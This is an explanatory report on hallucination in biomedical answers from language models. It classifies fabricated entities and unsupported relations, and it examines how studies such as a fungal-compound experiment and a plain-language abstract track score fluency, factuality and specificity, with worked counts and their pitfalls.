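# Hallucination in biomedical question answering by language models: fabricated entities, unsupported relations and how they are measured

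## What counts as a hallucination in a biomedical answer

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People ask chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, biomedical questions like what a compound is, which organism makes it, or which drug treats a disease. Some of the answers contain hallucinations, which here means fluent model output that is false or lacks support. The term covers several different kinds of failure, and a method that catches one kind can miss another.

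In *Large Language Models, scientific knowledge and factuality*, Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues (2023) gave language models the names of ten compounds that fungi make and had experts check the answers. Three of the answers show how widely they varied.

- BioGPT-Large, a model that Microsoft trained on abstracts of biomedical papers, described chloromonilicin as "a new antibiotic produced by a strain of Streptomyces". Streptomyces is a real genus of bacteria and the source of many real antibiotics. Chloromonilicin comes from a fungus, *Monilinia fructicola*.
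- OpenAI's GPT-3 described myriocin as a drug "derived from the fungus Streptomyces myriocin". No such species exists. The name is a genus of bacteria with the compound's own name stuck on the end.
- BioGPT, a smaller sibling of BioGPT-Large, wrote: "Alternariol is a compound with a wide range of biological activities." The experts marked this true. It would be about as true of caffeine.

GPT-3 dates from 2020 and the two BioGPT models from 2022, so these answers illustrate kinds of error but don't show how often a 2026 model makes them.

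### The kinds of error

An entity is a named thing, such as a species, gene, compound, disease or published paper. A relation is a statement that links two entities. The error in the chloromonilicin answer is a wrong relation, because both entities are real but the link between them is false. Often a checker can establish only that the chosen source contains no evidence for a link, and it is then more accurate to call the link an unsupported relation than a wrong one.

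A fabricated entity is a name presented as real that refers to nothing, such as "Streptomyces myriocin". BioGPT produced another when it attributed ergosterol to the fungus "Ergoderma lucidum", apparently a blend of ergosterol and *Ganoderma lucidum*, a real mushroom that contains it. Newer models also fabricate entities. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. PGGB is a program for building pangenome graphs, which represent many genomes at once. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude offered an investment fund. A fabricated entity can also come from the user's question, when the model accepts a made-up name and describes it. Some tests include such names on purpose.

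An otherwise correct answer can also contain wrong details. ChatGPT correctly called aphidicolin a tetracyclic diterpene but gave it 18 carbon atoms, although a diterpene skeleton has 20. It also made errors in the year of a compound's discovery, the discoverer's name and the chemical class. Wysocka and colleagues regard a wrong date of first isolation as a minor hallucination and a wrong description or producer as a major one, but their scoring failed an answer for either. The distinction between wrong details and wrong relations is partly a convention, since "aphidicolin has the formula so-and-so" is also a relation, with a formula in place of the second entity.

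The alternariol sentence contains no falsehood, so it is not a hallucination in the sense used here, but it is less detailed than the question requires. Sentences this vague are hard to score as true or false. BioGPT also wrote that verrucarin A has "a unique structure and a unique mechanism of action", and the experts marked that sentence false, even though they gave it the same comment as the alternariol sentence, that it was a general description the model repeated several times. They may have read "unique" as a claim that could be false.

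Published schemes classify hallucinations differently. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compared the error categories of existing hallucination benchmarks and found that they correspond many-to-many. "Fabrication", for example, does not always mean inventing an entity. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) illustrates "factual fabrication" with a nonexistent invention, the "chromoflare device", but its definition also includes overclaims about real things. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) classifies an invented species, the "Parisian tiger", under "unverifiability" and puts invented references in a separate class. Readers therefore can't tell from the label alone whether a paper's fabrication rate is a rate of fabricated entities.

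### How a model produces a false sentence

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of documents. Further training then steers it towards helpful answers. None of these steps involves looking up a fact. In *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) explain to life scientists that the same mechanism produces accurate and fabricated content with equal fluency and confidence, and that the output carries no reliable signal of which is which.

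Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical explanation for why a model gets the grammar right and the fungus wrong. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model can learn them. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only if it appears often enough in the training text.

Their proof turns the text generator into a classifier. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. Count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and test this rule on a mixture, half valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half errors drawn at random. If the rule misclassifies a share $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ of the mixture (the subscript stands for "is it valid"), then the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

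$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta .$$

The fraction is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. When true and false statements look alike, the classifier and the generator must both fail. In a simplified setting where facts follow no pattern, the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the training text contains no errors. This result applies to models straight out of pretraining, and later training does reduce the rate.

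Biologists have described more than 150,000 species of fungi, so a question about which species produces a compound has many plausible wrong answers. Two-part Latin names are common in biology training data, but the link between chloromonilicin and *Monilinia fructicola* is rare. Wysocka and colleagues counted two references for it. A model that has learned how antibiotics are usually described but has not learned this fact could plausibly write "Streptomyces". That is a guess about one answer, but it would explain why the sentence reads so well.

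Someone who can write a smooth paragraph about sphingolipid synthesis has usually studied it, so fluency is at least weak evidence of a human author's knowledge. This inference does not hold for a language model, which can learn the style without learning the facts.

Most chatbots can now search the web before they answer, which helps, but a model can still misread a paper it retrieves. Sharpton and colleagues write that such tools relocate the verification problem "rather than dissolving it". The checker then has to compare the answer with both the paper and the facts.

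### Factuality and faithfulness

A statement is factual if it agrees with established knowledge about the world, and faithful if it agrees with the text the model was working from. Usually a statement is both or neither, but there are exceptions. Suppose a user asks for a summary of BioGPT-Large's sentence about chloromonilicin, which wrongly names Streptomyces as the source. A summary that repeats the error is faithful but false, while one that names the correct source, *Monilinia fructicola*, is true but unfaithful because the pasted text doesn't mention it. Which summary counts as a hallucination depends on what the user wanted, and benchmark designers have to decide that in advance.

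In some settings, faithfulness to the source is the only sensible criterion. *CuraView* (2026), a system for finding errors in clinical documents, checks each sentence against the individual patient's record. If a discharge summary mentions an appendectomy that never took place, checking a textbook won't reveal the error, because appendectomies are common. The record may not contradict the sentence either, but simply not mention an appendectomy. CuraView therefore treats invented events as suspicious because they lack evidence, and keeps them separate from direct conflicts.

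Belikova and Rykov generalize this distinction by classifying a statement as supported, contradicted or undetermined relative to a given body of evidence. A scheme with only two labels has to assign undetermined statements to one of them. Belikova and Rykov also attach a date to world knowledge, which matters because facts change. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* gives the statement that 19 countries use the euro as an example of a factual error, with 20 as the correct number. The correct number was 19 until the end of 2022, then 20 until Bulgaria joined in January 2026.

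### Triples, ontologies and grounding

A relation is easier to check when the sentence is reduced to a triple of subject, predicate and object. The triple below gives the correct statement about chloromonilicin, with database identifiers for its parts.

| Part of the triple | Name | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | (+)-chloromonilicin | PubChem 121225493 |
| Predicate | found in taxon | Wikidata P703 |
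| Object | *Monilinia fructicola* | MycoBank 236989 |

A reference source is any database, ontology, textbook or literature that a checker compares an answer with. Examples include PubChem, a database of chemicals, MycoBank, a register of fungal names, and Wikidata, a general store of facts in triple form. An ontology is a curated list of a field's entities with identifiers, definitions and formal relations between them. In *Large Language Models in Bio-Ontology Research*, Manda (2025) reviews the main ones in biology, including the Gene Ontology, the Human Phenotype Ontology for clinical abnormalities, and ChEBI for chemicals of biological interest. ChEBI has a class for antimicrobial agents and records which compounds play that role. Wysocka and colleagues used these records to decide which of their compounds counted as antibiotics.

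Grounding means matching a name in a text to an identifier. In BioGPT-Large's triple *chloromonilicin, found in taxon, Streptomyces*, both the subject and the object can be grounded, since any general taxonomy includes the genus. The checker then looks for a link between the two identifiers and finds none. With "Streptomyces myriocin", the check stops earlier because the species name has no identifier. The phrase "a wide range of biological activities" can hardly be turned into a triple.

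A missing identifier or link does not prove that an answer is wrong. Species names change, and the experiment's dataset lists the fungus that produces verrucarin A as both *Myrothecium verrucaria* and *Albifimbria verrucaria*, with a different identifier for each. A checker who had only one name would reject a correct answer that used the other. The dataset also omits some true links. It gives *Monilinia fructicola* as the only source of chloromonilicin, but the experts' comment on BioGPT-Large's answer adds a second fungus, *Alternaria sonchi*. A mechanical comparison with the dataset would have marked "Alternaria sonchi" as unsupported, even though it is a correct answer.

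### The dispute over the word

Many researchers dislike the term "hallucination". *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) sets out the objection that a hallucination is a false perception and language models perceive nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the word in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* but concede that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) ask for a more precise metaphor and propose "confabulation", the clinical term for false stories that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer "bullshit" because models generate text without regard to whether it is true. In a survey of researchers cited in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), 40.46% favoured "fabrication".

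The objection to the metaphor seems fair, but the replacements also have problems. "Fabrication" fits "Streptomyces myriocin" but fits poorly with the chloromonilicin answer, where every name is real. "Confabulation" already has two conflicting technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details like the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right variant of the KRAS protein and sometimes another. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses it for errors that stay the same however the question is phrased.

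This report therefore keeps the term "hallucination" in the broad sense of fluent output that is false or unsupported, but each study's results need to be reported with its own narrower definition. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a November 2026 review of 21 sources, did not pool their results, partly because the definitions differed so much.

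### Who asks, and what an error costs

Curators read papers and enter the findings into databases and ontologies. Manda describes systems that draft new terms and definitions for them. Expert evaluators found the results largely acceptable, although it took domain specialists to notice the subtler mistakes. A fabricated entity is fairly easy to stop here because an entry needs an identifier. A wrong relation between real entities is worse because, once a curator accepts it, it carries over into every analysis that uses the ontology.

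A false answer wastes laboratory time if a drug discovery team acts on it. For example, a team that relied on BioGPT-Large's answer would grow bacteria to obtain a compound that a fungus makes. A vague answer wastes little more than the time spent reading it. When researchers use models to survey the literature, Sharpton and colleagues warn, errors can pass through systematic reviews and clinical guidelines into patient care.

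*Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on infectious-disease consultation, describes a management plan that GPT-3.5 wrote for a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. The plan was detailed and orderly, but it recommended starting antiretroviral drugs at once, which a randomised trial had shown to increase deaths compared with waiting. It also proposed treating the raised pressure in the skull with medication instead of draining fluid. The drugs, the disease and the procedures all exist, so a check for fabricated names alone would have missed these errors.

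Patients often lack the training to notice such a mistake and may have nobody at hand who would. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) list errors in doses, drug interactions and diagnostic criteria among those that can threaten a life. They define medical hallucination as any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content. By that definition, even an answer with no false sentences could count if it left out a warning the patient needed.

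## Scoring fluency, factuality and specificity in separate steps

Marking an answer only as right or wrong doesn't show why it failed. Broken sentences, a fluent paragraph about the wrong fungus and a true statement that would fit any compound would all score zero, although only the fluent paragraph is a hallucination. Wysocka and colleagues designed their experiment on fungal compounds to distinguish these failures. They posted it as a preprint in May 2023 and published the final version in the *Journal of Biomedical Informatics* in September 2024, where they present it as a framework for streamlining expert evaluation. Few people know fungal chemistry well, and the framework is meant to spare them from reading answers that anyone could reject.

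### How the steps work

Each answer gets a 0 or a 1 at each step, and a 0 ends its evaluation.

1. A non-expert screens the answer for fluency, fit to the prompt and coherence. An answer fits the prompt if it responds to what the prompt asked, and it is coherent if its sentences make sense together.
2. An expert checks whether the answer is true.
3. The expert checks whether a true answer is specific enough.

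BioGPT-Large's claim that Streptomyces makes chloromonilicin is fluent and addresses the question, so it fails only on factuality. BioGPT's sentence about the "wide range of biological activities" of alternariol is true, so it fails only on specificity. GPT-3's fabricated entity, "Streptomyces myriocin", gets the same scores as the false chloromonilicin claim, so the scores don't separate fabricated entities from wrong relations. Evaluators have to read the failed answers to learn which kind of error a model makes.

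The marks are also all or nothing, so an answer loses as much for a wrong year of discovery as for naming the wrong fungus. This makes marking simple, but it penalises models that give more detail, because any error in the added detail fails the whole answer.

The order of the steps also affects the scores. Wysocka and colleagues check truth before specificity, so the vague but true alternariol sentence raises BioGPT's factuality score and lowers its specificity score. If an evaluator discards vague claims before checking truth, the sentence counts neither for the model nor against it. Factuality percentages from the two schemes are therefore not comparable, even for the same model. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), an evaluation on 2,500 scientific concepts, includes a test of whether people can agree on which claims are worth checking. Its two annotators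 agreed that "Exosomes can carry genetic material" was worth checking, and they agreed most readily when a claim was either plainly verifiable or plainly vague.

### The compounds, prompts and reviewers

Wysocka and colleagues tested eleven models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and the two BioGPT models, on ten compounds from a dataset of 246 pairs, each linking a compound to a fungus that makes it. They wrote 15 prompts, using four to ask for a definition of the compound and eleven to ask, in different words, which fungus it comes from. Each model produced 40 definitions and 110 answers about fungi, for a total of 1,650 answers across all the models.

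Two expert reviewers each marked all three steps, so no non-expert did the screening. The experiment therefore did not test the proposed division of labour between non-experts and experts, which is the framework's purpose.

A non-expert screener who passes a bad answer wastes a minute of the expert's time, but if the screener rejects a good one, nobody looks at it again. This could easily happen to a correct answer that looks odd, such as one that gives two Latin names for the fungus that produces verrucarin A. Coherence is also harder to judge without training than fluency, because a paragraph can contradict itself in ways only a chemist would notice, such as calling a compound a diterpene and giving it 18 carbon atoms.

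In the preprint's abstract, Wysocka and colleagues report that GPT-4 gave a true definition for 70% of the compounds and a true fungus relation in 43.6% of cases. They report 30% on both tasks for BioGPT-Large, the best open model, with the best-performing prompt. The relation scores are not quite comparable. GPT-4's score covers all eleven prompt wordings (48 of 110 answers), while a score for one prompt covers only ten answers, and choosing the best prompt after seeing the results inflates the score. The real gap between the two models on relations was probably wider than 13.6 percentage points.

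### Following three models through the steps

The table shows the results of each scoring step for the 110 relation answers from three models. Between the screening and the factuality judgement, it also shows how many answers named a fungus and how many named a correct one.

| Model | Passed screening | Named a fungus | Named a right fungus | Entirely true | True and specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
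| GPT-4 | 87 | 77 | 56 | 48 | 48 |
| ChatGPT | 103 | 101 | 49 | 35 | 35 |
| BioGPT | 62 | 57 | 15 | 10 | 2 |

ChatGPT did best on the screening, giving a readable, relevant answer 94% of the time, but about two thirds of those answers contained something false. GPT-4 did best on factual accuracy. This difference in ranking is the study's most direct support for keeping the scores separate, since a combined score would have hidden it.

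ChatGPT also had more answers that named a right fungus but were not entirely true because of another detail, with 14 of 49 compared with eight of 56 for GPT-4. A curator who wanted only the name of the fungus could still have used these answers, so the score for right fungi is better for that purpose. A reader who intended to rely on the whole paragraph would need the stricter score, which counts only answers that are entirely true.

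On this task, the specificity step removed none of the true answers from GPT-4 or ChatGPT, but it removed eight of the ten from BioGPT, the weakest of the three models. This lowered the share of questions BioGPT was credited with answering truthfully from 9% to below 2%. The step would matter more if developers trained models to avoid errors by being vague, since vague answers can easily pass a truth check. A later section covers finer ways to grade specificity than a 0 or a 1.

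### What the errors had in common

Models tended to name *Aspergillus*, a genus of moulds that appears very often in the scientific literature. Wysocka and colleagues describe this as a bias towards over-represented entities. The bias produces some correct answers as well as wrong ones, because some of the compounds do occur in *Aspergillus*. Of BioGPT's 15 answers with a correct fungus, the paper says in one place that 11 named *Aspergillus* and in another that 13 did. A program that always answered "Aspergillus" would also have got those right, so its score would be a useful baseline. BioGPT might not have beaten it by much.

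Ergosterol makes the problem worse because it is a normal component of fungal cell membranes, so almost any fungus a model names will contain it. A correct answer for ergosterol is therefore weak evidence of what the model has learned, while one for chloromonilicin, which has two references, is much stronger evidence.

*The unacknowledged co-author*, a 2026 article on plant metabolomics (the study of the small molecules in plants), describes the same bias and calls it "canonical overrepresentation". When researchers ask a model to interpret a list of signals from a plant extract, it disproportionately suggests compounds that are well represented in databases, such as rutin and catechin. The article also cites the MetaBench benchmark, on which models were much more accurate for compounds with low entry numbers in the Human Metabolome Database. Those entries are older and have had more time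 to accumulate annotations. This fits the idea that a model's knowledge of a fact depends on how often the fact appeared in training.

Models also confused similar words. When asked about the compound conidiogenone, they wrote about conidiation, the process by which moulds form asexual spores. Conidiogenone is named for its ability to trigger this process. A model whose training data rarely mentions the compound but often mentions the process can produce several accurate sentences on the wrong subject. It is unclear which scoring step should reject such an answer. An expert would see at once that it doesn't fit the prompt, but a non-expert who knew neither word might well pass it.

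Models also built the names of fungi from the names of compounds, as in "Streptomyces myriocin". This sometimes gives the right fungus, because chemists often name a compound after its source. Alternariol comes from *Alternaria*, verrucarin A from *Myrothecium verrucaria* and chloromonilicin from *Monilinia*. An expert who marks "Alternaria" as correct therefore can't tell whether the model knew the fact or guessed it from the spelling. A fairer test of knowledge would use compounds whose names don't hint at their source.

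Changing the wording of the prompt sometimes changed which fungus a model named for a compound, which makes the pooled totals hard to interpret. GPT-4's 48 true answers out of 110 could mean that it answered correctly nearly every time for only four or five compounds, or less than half the time for each of the ten. In the second case, no single answer would be reliable, though asking several times and comparing the answers might help. A table of results by compound and prompt would distinguish the two cases.

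### Three hallucination rates for GPT-4

The counts for GPT-4 support three different hallucination rates, depending on which answers count as errors and which answers they are divided by.

The highest figure comes from subtracting the 48 true answers from all 110, which leaves 62, or 56%. But 23 of those 62 stopped at the screening, including replies in which GPT-4 asked for more context instead of naming a fungus. It is fair to give a request for context a 0 for fit to the prompt, since it doesn't answer the question. But it isn't a hallucination, because it makes no false statement about the compound.

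Excluding those 23 answers leaves 39 that passed the screening and contained something false. These are 45% of the 87 answers that passed and 35% of all 110. The table below includes the same percentages for the other two models.

| Model | All answers not entirely true, out of 110 | False answers, out of those that passed screening | False answers, out of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62 (56%) | 39 of 87 (45%) | 39 (35%) |
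| ChatGPT | 75 (68%) | 68 of 103 (66%) | 68 (62%) |
| BioGPT | 100 (91%) | 52 of 62 (84%) | 52 (47%) |

GPT-4 has the lowest rate in all columns. ChatGPT comes second and BioGPT third in the first two columns, but they swap places in the last. Answers that fail the screening never reach the truth check, so a model that produced only gibberish would score 0% there. BioGPT ranks ahead of ChatGPT in that column only because so many of its answers failed the screening.

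GPT-4 fails to give a true answer to 56% of questions, which is the relevant rate for someone who wants to use it as a database, though "failure rate" would be a better name for it. Of its readable answers, 45% are false, which is the relevant rate for someone deciding whether to believe one. The chance that a question will produce a readable false answer is 35%. This is a minimum for false answers of any kind, because nobody counts the false statements in answers that have already failed the screening.

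The paper reports these numbers inconsistently. It gives GPT-4's hallucination rate as 56% in one place and 54.4% in another, and only 56% fits the counts, because no whole number of answers out of 110 comes to 54.4%. Wysocka and colleagues also write that GPT-4 did not name wrong fungi, but in their table only 56 of the 77 answers that name a fungus name a right one. The other 21, about one in four, are wrong. A user therefore can't trust every name GPT-4 gives, as they could if it always either named the right fungus or asked for context.

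### Whether fluency needs a score of its own

There would be less reason to score fluency and factuality separately if fluent models were generally also truthful, because an evaluator could then predict factuality from fluency, which is easier to measure. Ondov, Xia and colleagues (2025) report something close to this from a larger evaluation, in *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track*. In two rounds of a competition at the Text Retrieval Conference, held in 2023 and 2024, teams built systems that rewrite the abstracts of biomedical papers, sentence by sentence, in language a patient can follow. The most fluent systems were generally also rated highly factual.

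For the 2023 competition, science-writing experts marked 40 abstracts on a three-point scale, which the organisers converted to a score from 0 to 100. The experts judged fluency on every sentence. Because faithfulness takes longer to judge, they marked it on only three sentences per abstract, the ones most relevant to the health question the abstract was meant to answer. The results are from the first round of marking.

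| System | Underlying model | Fluency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLABA_2 | GPT-3.5, whole abstract at once | 95.25 | 88.46 |
| PLABA_1 | GPT-3.5, sentence by sentence | 93.53 | 94.02 |
| MasonNLP_1 | GPT-4 | 93.49 | 90.60 |
| BoschAI_1 | Llama 13B, trained for the task | 92.96 | 94.44 |
| BeeManc_1 | BART-large | 91.57 | 70.51 |
| PLABA_3 | Falcon 7B | 87.00 | 18.80 |
| PT3M_1 | BioBART | 18.17 | 8.97 |

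The general finding holds here, since the four most fluent systems all scored above 88 for faithfulness and the least fluent system was also the least faithful. But without PT3M_1, whose output was barely readable, the fluency scores span about 8 points and the faithfulness scores about 76. PLABA_3 wrote nearly as fluently as the leading systems but was wrong most of the time, so an evaluator who saw only the fluency scores would have rated it only slightly below them.

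Ondov and colleagues quote some of the output from PLABA_3, which ran on a small open model. The original abstract described a study of vision after surgery for a detached retina, using a database at the University of Colorado. PLABA_3 described a study of "100 consecutive eyes" and kept referring to the 100 eyes, a number that appears nowhere in the source. The output matched the subject and style of a research abstract, so a screener without the source would have had little reason to reject it.

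Even PLABA_1, one of the best systems, invented results. It received each abstract one sentence at a time, with labels marking the original sentence and the simplified one. After rewriting a sentence about 308 women who had recently given birth, it continued the pattern by inventing another "original" sentence and simplifying it. It wrote that 61.4% of the women had neck and shoulder pain, although it had not yet been given the study's results. The rest of the excerpt was accurate, which makes the invented figure harder to suspect. Wysocka and colleagues' screening might have helped, because the stray labels show that the output doesn't fit the prompt, but checking fluency alone would not have caught the error.

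The two studies also measured different things. The TREC systems had the abstract in front of them and only had to convey its content. The experts judged faithfulness to that abstract and were told not to compare it with medical consensus. Wysocka and colleagues gave their models no source, so the models had to name the fungus from what they had learned in training. ChatGPT could pass the screening 103 times out of 110 but be entirely true only 35 times because a model can write well without knowing the fact. When the source is supplied, a capable model has the facts and can write them up well, so the two scores rise together. The TREC result is therefore good evidence about rewriting and summarising, but weak evidence about answering from memory.

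Where fluency and factual accuracy are correlated, the correlation is between systems, because stronger models are better at both. Fluency can therefore help someone choose between a strong model and a weak one, but it doesn't help them decide which of a strong model's answers to believe, since nearly all of them are fluent.

Ondov and colleagues stopped scoring fluency in 2024, explaining that 98% of the outputs marked in 2023 had perfect fluency. That figure can't hold for all outputs, according to their own table. A perfect mark counts as 100 and the other marks as 50 or 0, so the share of perfect marks can't exceed the average score, which is about 91 over both rounds, including the human-written versions. The 98% may come from three abstracts that more than one annotator marked, for which the appendix reports a similar figure. Either way, the score distinguished little between outputs.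 On those three abstracts, agreement between annotators on the fluency of individual sentences was about −0.03, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, compared with 0.81 for faithfulness. The fluency figure is low even though the annotators gave mostly the same marks, because when marks vary so little, a few stray ones can push this statistic to zero.

Brevity replaced fluency, and the 2024 results show why averaging the remaining scores is risky. One system from the University of Amsterdam had the highest accuracy of all 19 entries, 97.72, but scored only 48.81 for simplicity. Its final score, an average of four marks, was 77.56. An entry called SIB_1 had an accuracy of 81.70 but a final score of 79.10, because its text was much simpler. An accurate text that is hard to read would serve a patient better than an easy one with errors, and Ondov and colleagues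 themselves recommend erring on the side of accuracy, but the average can rank the easier text higher. Wysocka and colleagues' framework avoids this problem because good style cannot compensate for a failure on factuality.

### How much expert time the screening saves

Wysocka and colleagues put the reduction in expert work at 33% and 46% for their two tasks. Answers that fail the screening never go to an expert, so the reduction depends on how poorly the models perform. On the relation task, the screening would have removed 48 of BioGPT's 110 answers, 23 of GPT-4's and only 7 of ChatGPT's. An evaluator testing ChatGPT alone would have reduced the expert's reading by about 6%, and would have needed a non-expert to read every answer first.

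Ondov and colleagues describe the same change over a longer period. Programs that simplified medical text by fixed rules made mostly grammatical errors and preserved the facts, whereas neural networks make mostly factual errors, often in perfect grammar. A fluency filter suited the older systems. When a model almost never writes a broken sentence, the screening can still catch answers that miss the question or decline to answer it, which was useful with GPT-4, but it no longer saves the expert much work.

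The later steps, which score factuality and specificity, are therefore the part of the framework most worth keeping. These remain separate problems however well a model writes, and judging either still takes a subject expert or a reliable substitute. In the screening step, a non-expert could separate answers that make a claim from those that ask for context or decline, instead of checking for bad grammar. The evaluator could then calculate the hallucination rate using only the answers that make a claim.

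### Newer models and later work

All the models in the experiment are long superseded. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and ChatGPT a few months before it, so we can't use the 43.6% figure to estimate how often a 2026 model would name the right fungus. Chemistry benchmarks suggest that models have improved a great deal. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, published in 2025, tested models on more than 2,700 questions and found that the best ones outperformed the best human chemists in the study on average, though they still struggled with some basic tasks and were overconfident. The test did not focus on rare fungal compounds, where a fact may appear in only a couple of papers, so it can't replace a repeat of the original experiment.

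No later study appears to have applied the framework to newer models. Doing so would take only 150 answers per model, but it would require some new compounds, because the original ten and their fungi appeared in a public paper in 2023 and current models may have trained on it.

Wysocka and colleagues found the models unfit to serve as a base of biomedical facts in the zero-shot setting, in which a model receives the question with no worked examples. They limited their conclusion to that setting and saw promise in larger, more specialised models with more human feedback. Some of the same researchers then had models extract facts from papers instead of asking the models for facts. *Accelerating Antibiotic Discovery with Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* (Delmas, Wysocka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that warns drug developers when a compound's antibiotic activity is already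 known. The system uses language models to find links between organisms, compounds and activity in the literature and stores them in a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by relations. It also resolves species names and synonyms, so that it does not count a fungus with two names as two fungi.

The error analysis covers six pieces of evidence that the system failed to retrieve, and these errors differ in kind from those in the 2023 experiment. In at least four cases, the system could not access the text it needed because the article was not publicly available or because the system processed only abstracts. For the compound T988 C, a model processed the right abstract but missed the relation. None of these failures gave the user a false statement, but a missed warning could still lead a company to spend money rediscovering a known antibiotic.

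In one case, the system instead overstated the evidence, reporting strong support for antibiotic activity of "isoprenoids" from the fungus *Acremonium butyri*. Isoprenoids are a large family of chemicals rather than a single molecule, and the articles behind the evidence were about antibiotics that attack the pathway by which organisms make isoprenoids. The names and articles in the record were all real, but an expert had to read the articles to find that they did not support the link.

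## Testing for invented species, diseases, genes and references

Fabricated entities are easier to test for than wrong relations because a tester can often find out whether a name refers to anything without being an expert. A model can invent a name, as GPT-3 did with "Streptomyces myriocin", or accept an invented name from the question. Testers measure how often a model invents names by collecting ordinary answers and looking up every name in them. To measure how often it accepts them, they put made-up names in questions and count the answers that treat those names as real. A low rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on the other, since a model that never invents a species could still describe one that a user made up.

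### Looking up a name

Looking up a name from an ordinary answer takes four steps.

1. Find the name in the text.
2. Normalise its spelling, for example by expanding "M. fructicola" to "Monilinia fructicola".
3. Resolve synonyms by replacing an old or informal name with the current one.
4. Search for the result in a reference source.

Mistakes in the first three steps can make a real name look fabricated or a fabricated name look real. Software that requires exact spelling rejects real names with typing errors, while software that allows approximate matches accepts fabricated names that resemble real ones. BioGPT's "Ergoderma lucidum" differs from *Ganoderma lucidum* by three letters, so a program that corrects small misspellings could change it to the real mushroom's name and accept it.

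Synonyms are a particular problem with fungi. Mycologists used to name the sexual and asexual forms of many fungi separately, so *Aspergillus nidulans* was also *Emericella nidulans*. They ended the practice in 2011, but both names remain in older papers, and models can learn either. Taxonomists also move species between genera, as they did with the fungus that makes verrucarin A, so the reference source needs to include both old and current names.

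Models also seem to have trouble with renamed species. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, asked 22 models how much is known about each of 3,884 real microbial species. Many of the species on which the models disagreed most had awkward names, such as those with a recently changed genus (*Metamycoplasma arthritidis*, for example), variant Latin endings (terra or terrae) or the prefix "pseudo".

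A new name can also lead a model to a false conclusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned *Brucella cytisi* to biosafety level 3, which is for dangerous pathogens, although the species belongs in level 1. Taxonomists had recently moved it into *Brucella*, a genus with several serious pathogens, and Münch and colleagues suspect that the model inferred the level from other *Brucella* species. The name is real and current, so checking that it exists would not reveal this error.

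Genes often have aliases besides their official symbol, and two genes can share an alias. "MLL2", for example, has referred to both KMT2B and KMT2D. A checker that links "MLL2" to only one of these genes could match the name to the wrong gene, and the look-up would still succeed.

Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, tested models on aliases directly. GeneTuring is a set of 1,600 questions about genes and DNA in 16 groups of 100, and Shang and colleagues marked 48,000 answers by hand. For the alias questions, they picked genes at random from a US government database, picked one alias for each and asked for the official symbol. If $A$ is the set of symbols in the answer and $B$ the set of correct ones, the score is

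$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

so an answer with the right symbol and two wrong ones scores one third. The formula discourages guessing, but it is unfair to shared aliases. A model that gave both genes for "MLL2" would score only one half, although that is the most complete answer.

### Identifiers that look right but are wrong

Biologists use identifiers to avoid these ambiguities. In the genome database Ensembl, for instance, the tumour-suppressor gene TP53 has the identifier ENSG00000141510. Nothing in the identifier shows which gene it refers to, so a model can match the two reliably only if it has memorised the pairing.

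One group of GeneTuring questions asks models to convert Ensembl identifiers to gene symbols. A May 2024 version of GPT-4o got 99% of them wrong without web access, and GPT-4o with web access got 99% right. The models rarely admitted that they couldn't do the conversion. GeneTuring's overall score discourages guessing by deducting a point for an entirely wrong answer and giving zero for admitting ignorance. Web access barely helped with questions about single-letter DNA variants. Shang and colleagues attribute this to how little the web contains about most of these variants. The results are for models from 2024 and earlier, but the questions are still in use, and *GeneGenie* (2026) uses them as its main test.

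Looking up an invented identifier exposes it only if that identifier is unassigned, and many identifier systems have few unassigned values. In the Human Phenotype Ontology, HP:0001250 means seizure and HP:0001251 means ataxia (poor coordination of movement), so a model that wrote 1 instead of 0 as the last digit would produce a valid identifier for the wrong symptom. PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, numbers its records roughly in sequence, so an invented number will often belong to an unrelated paper. *Beyond Multiple-Choice Accuracy* cites an early case in which ChatGPT made up article titles and PubMed numbers to support its answers.

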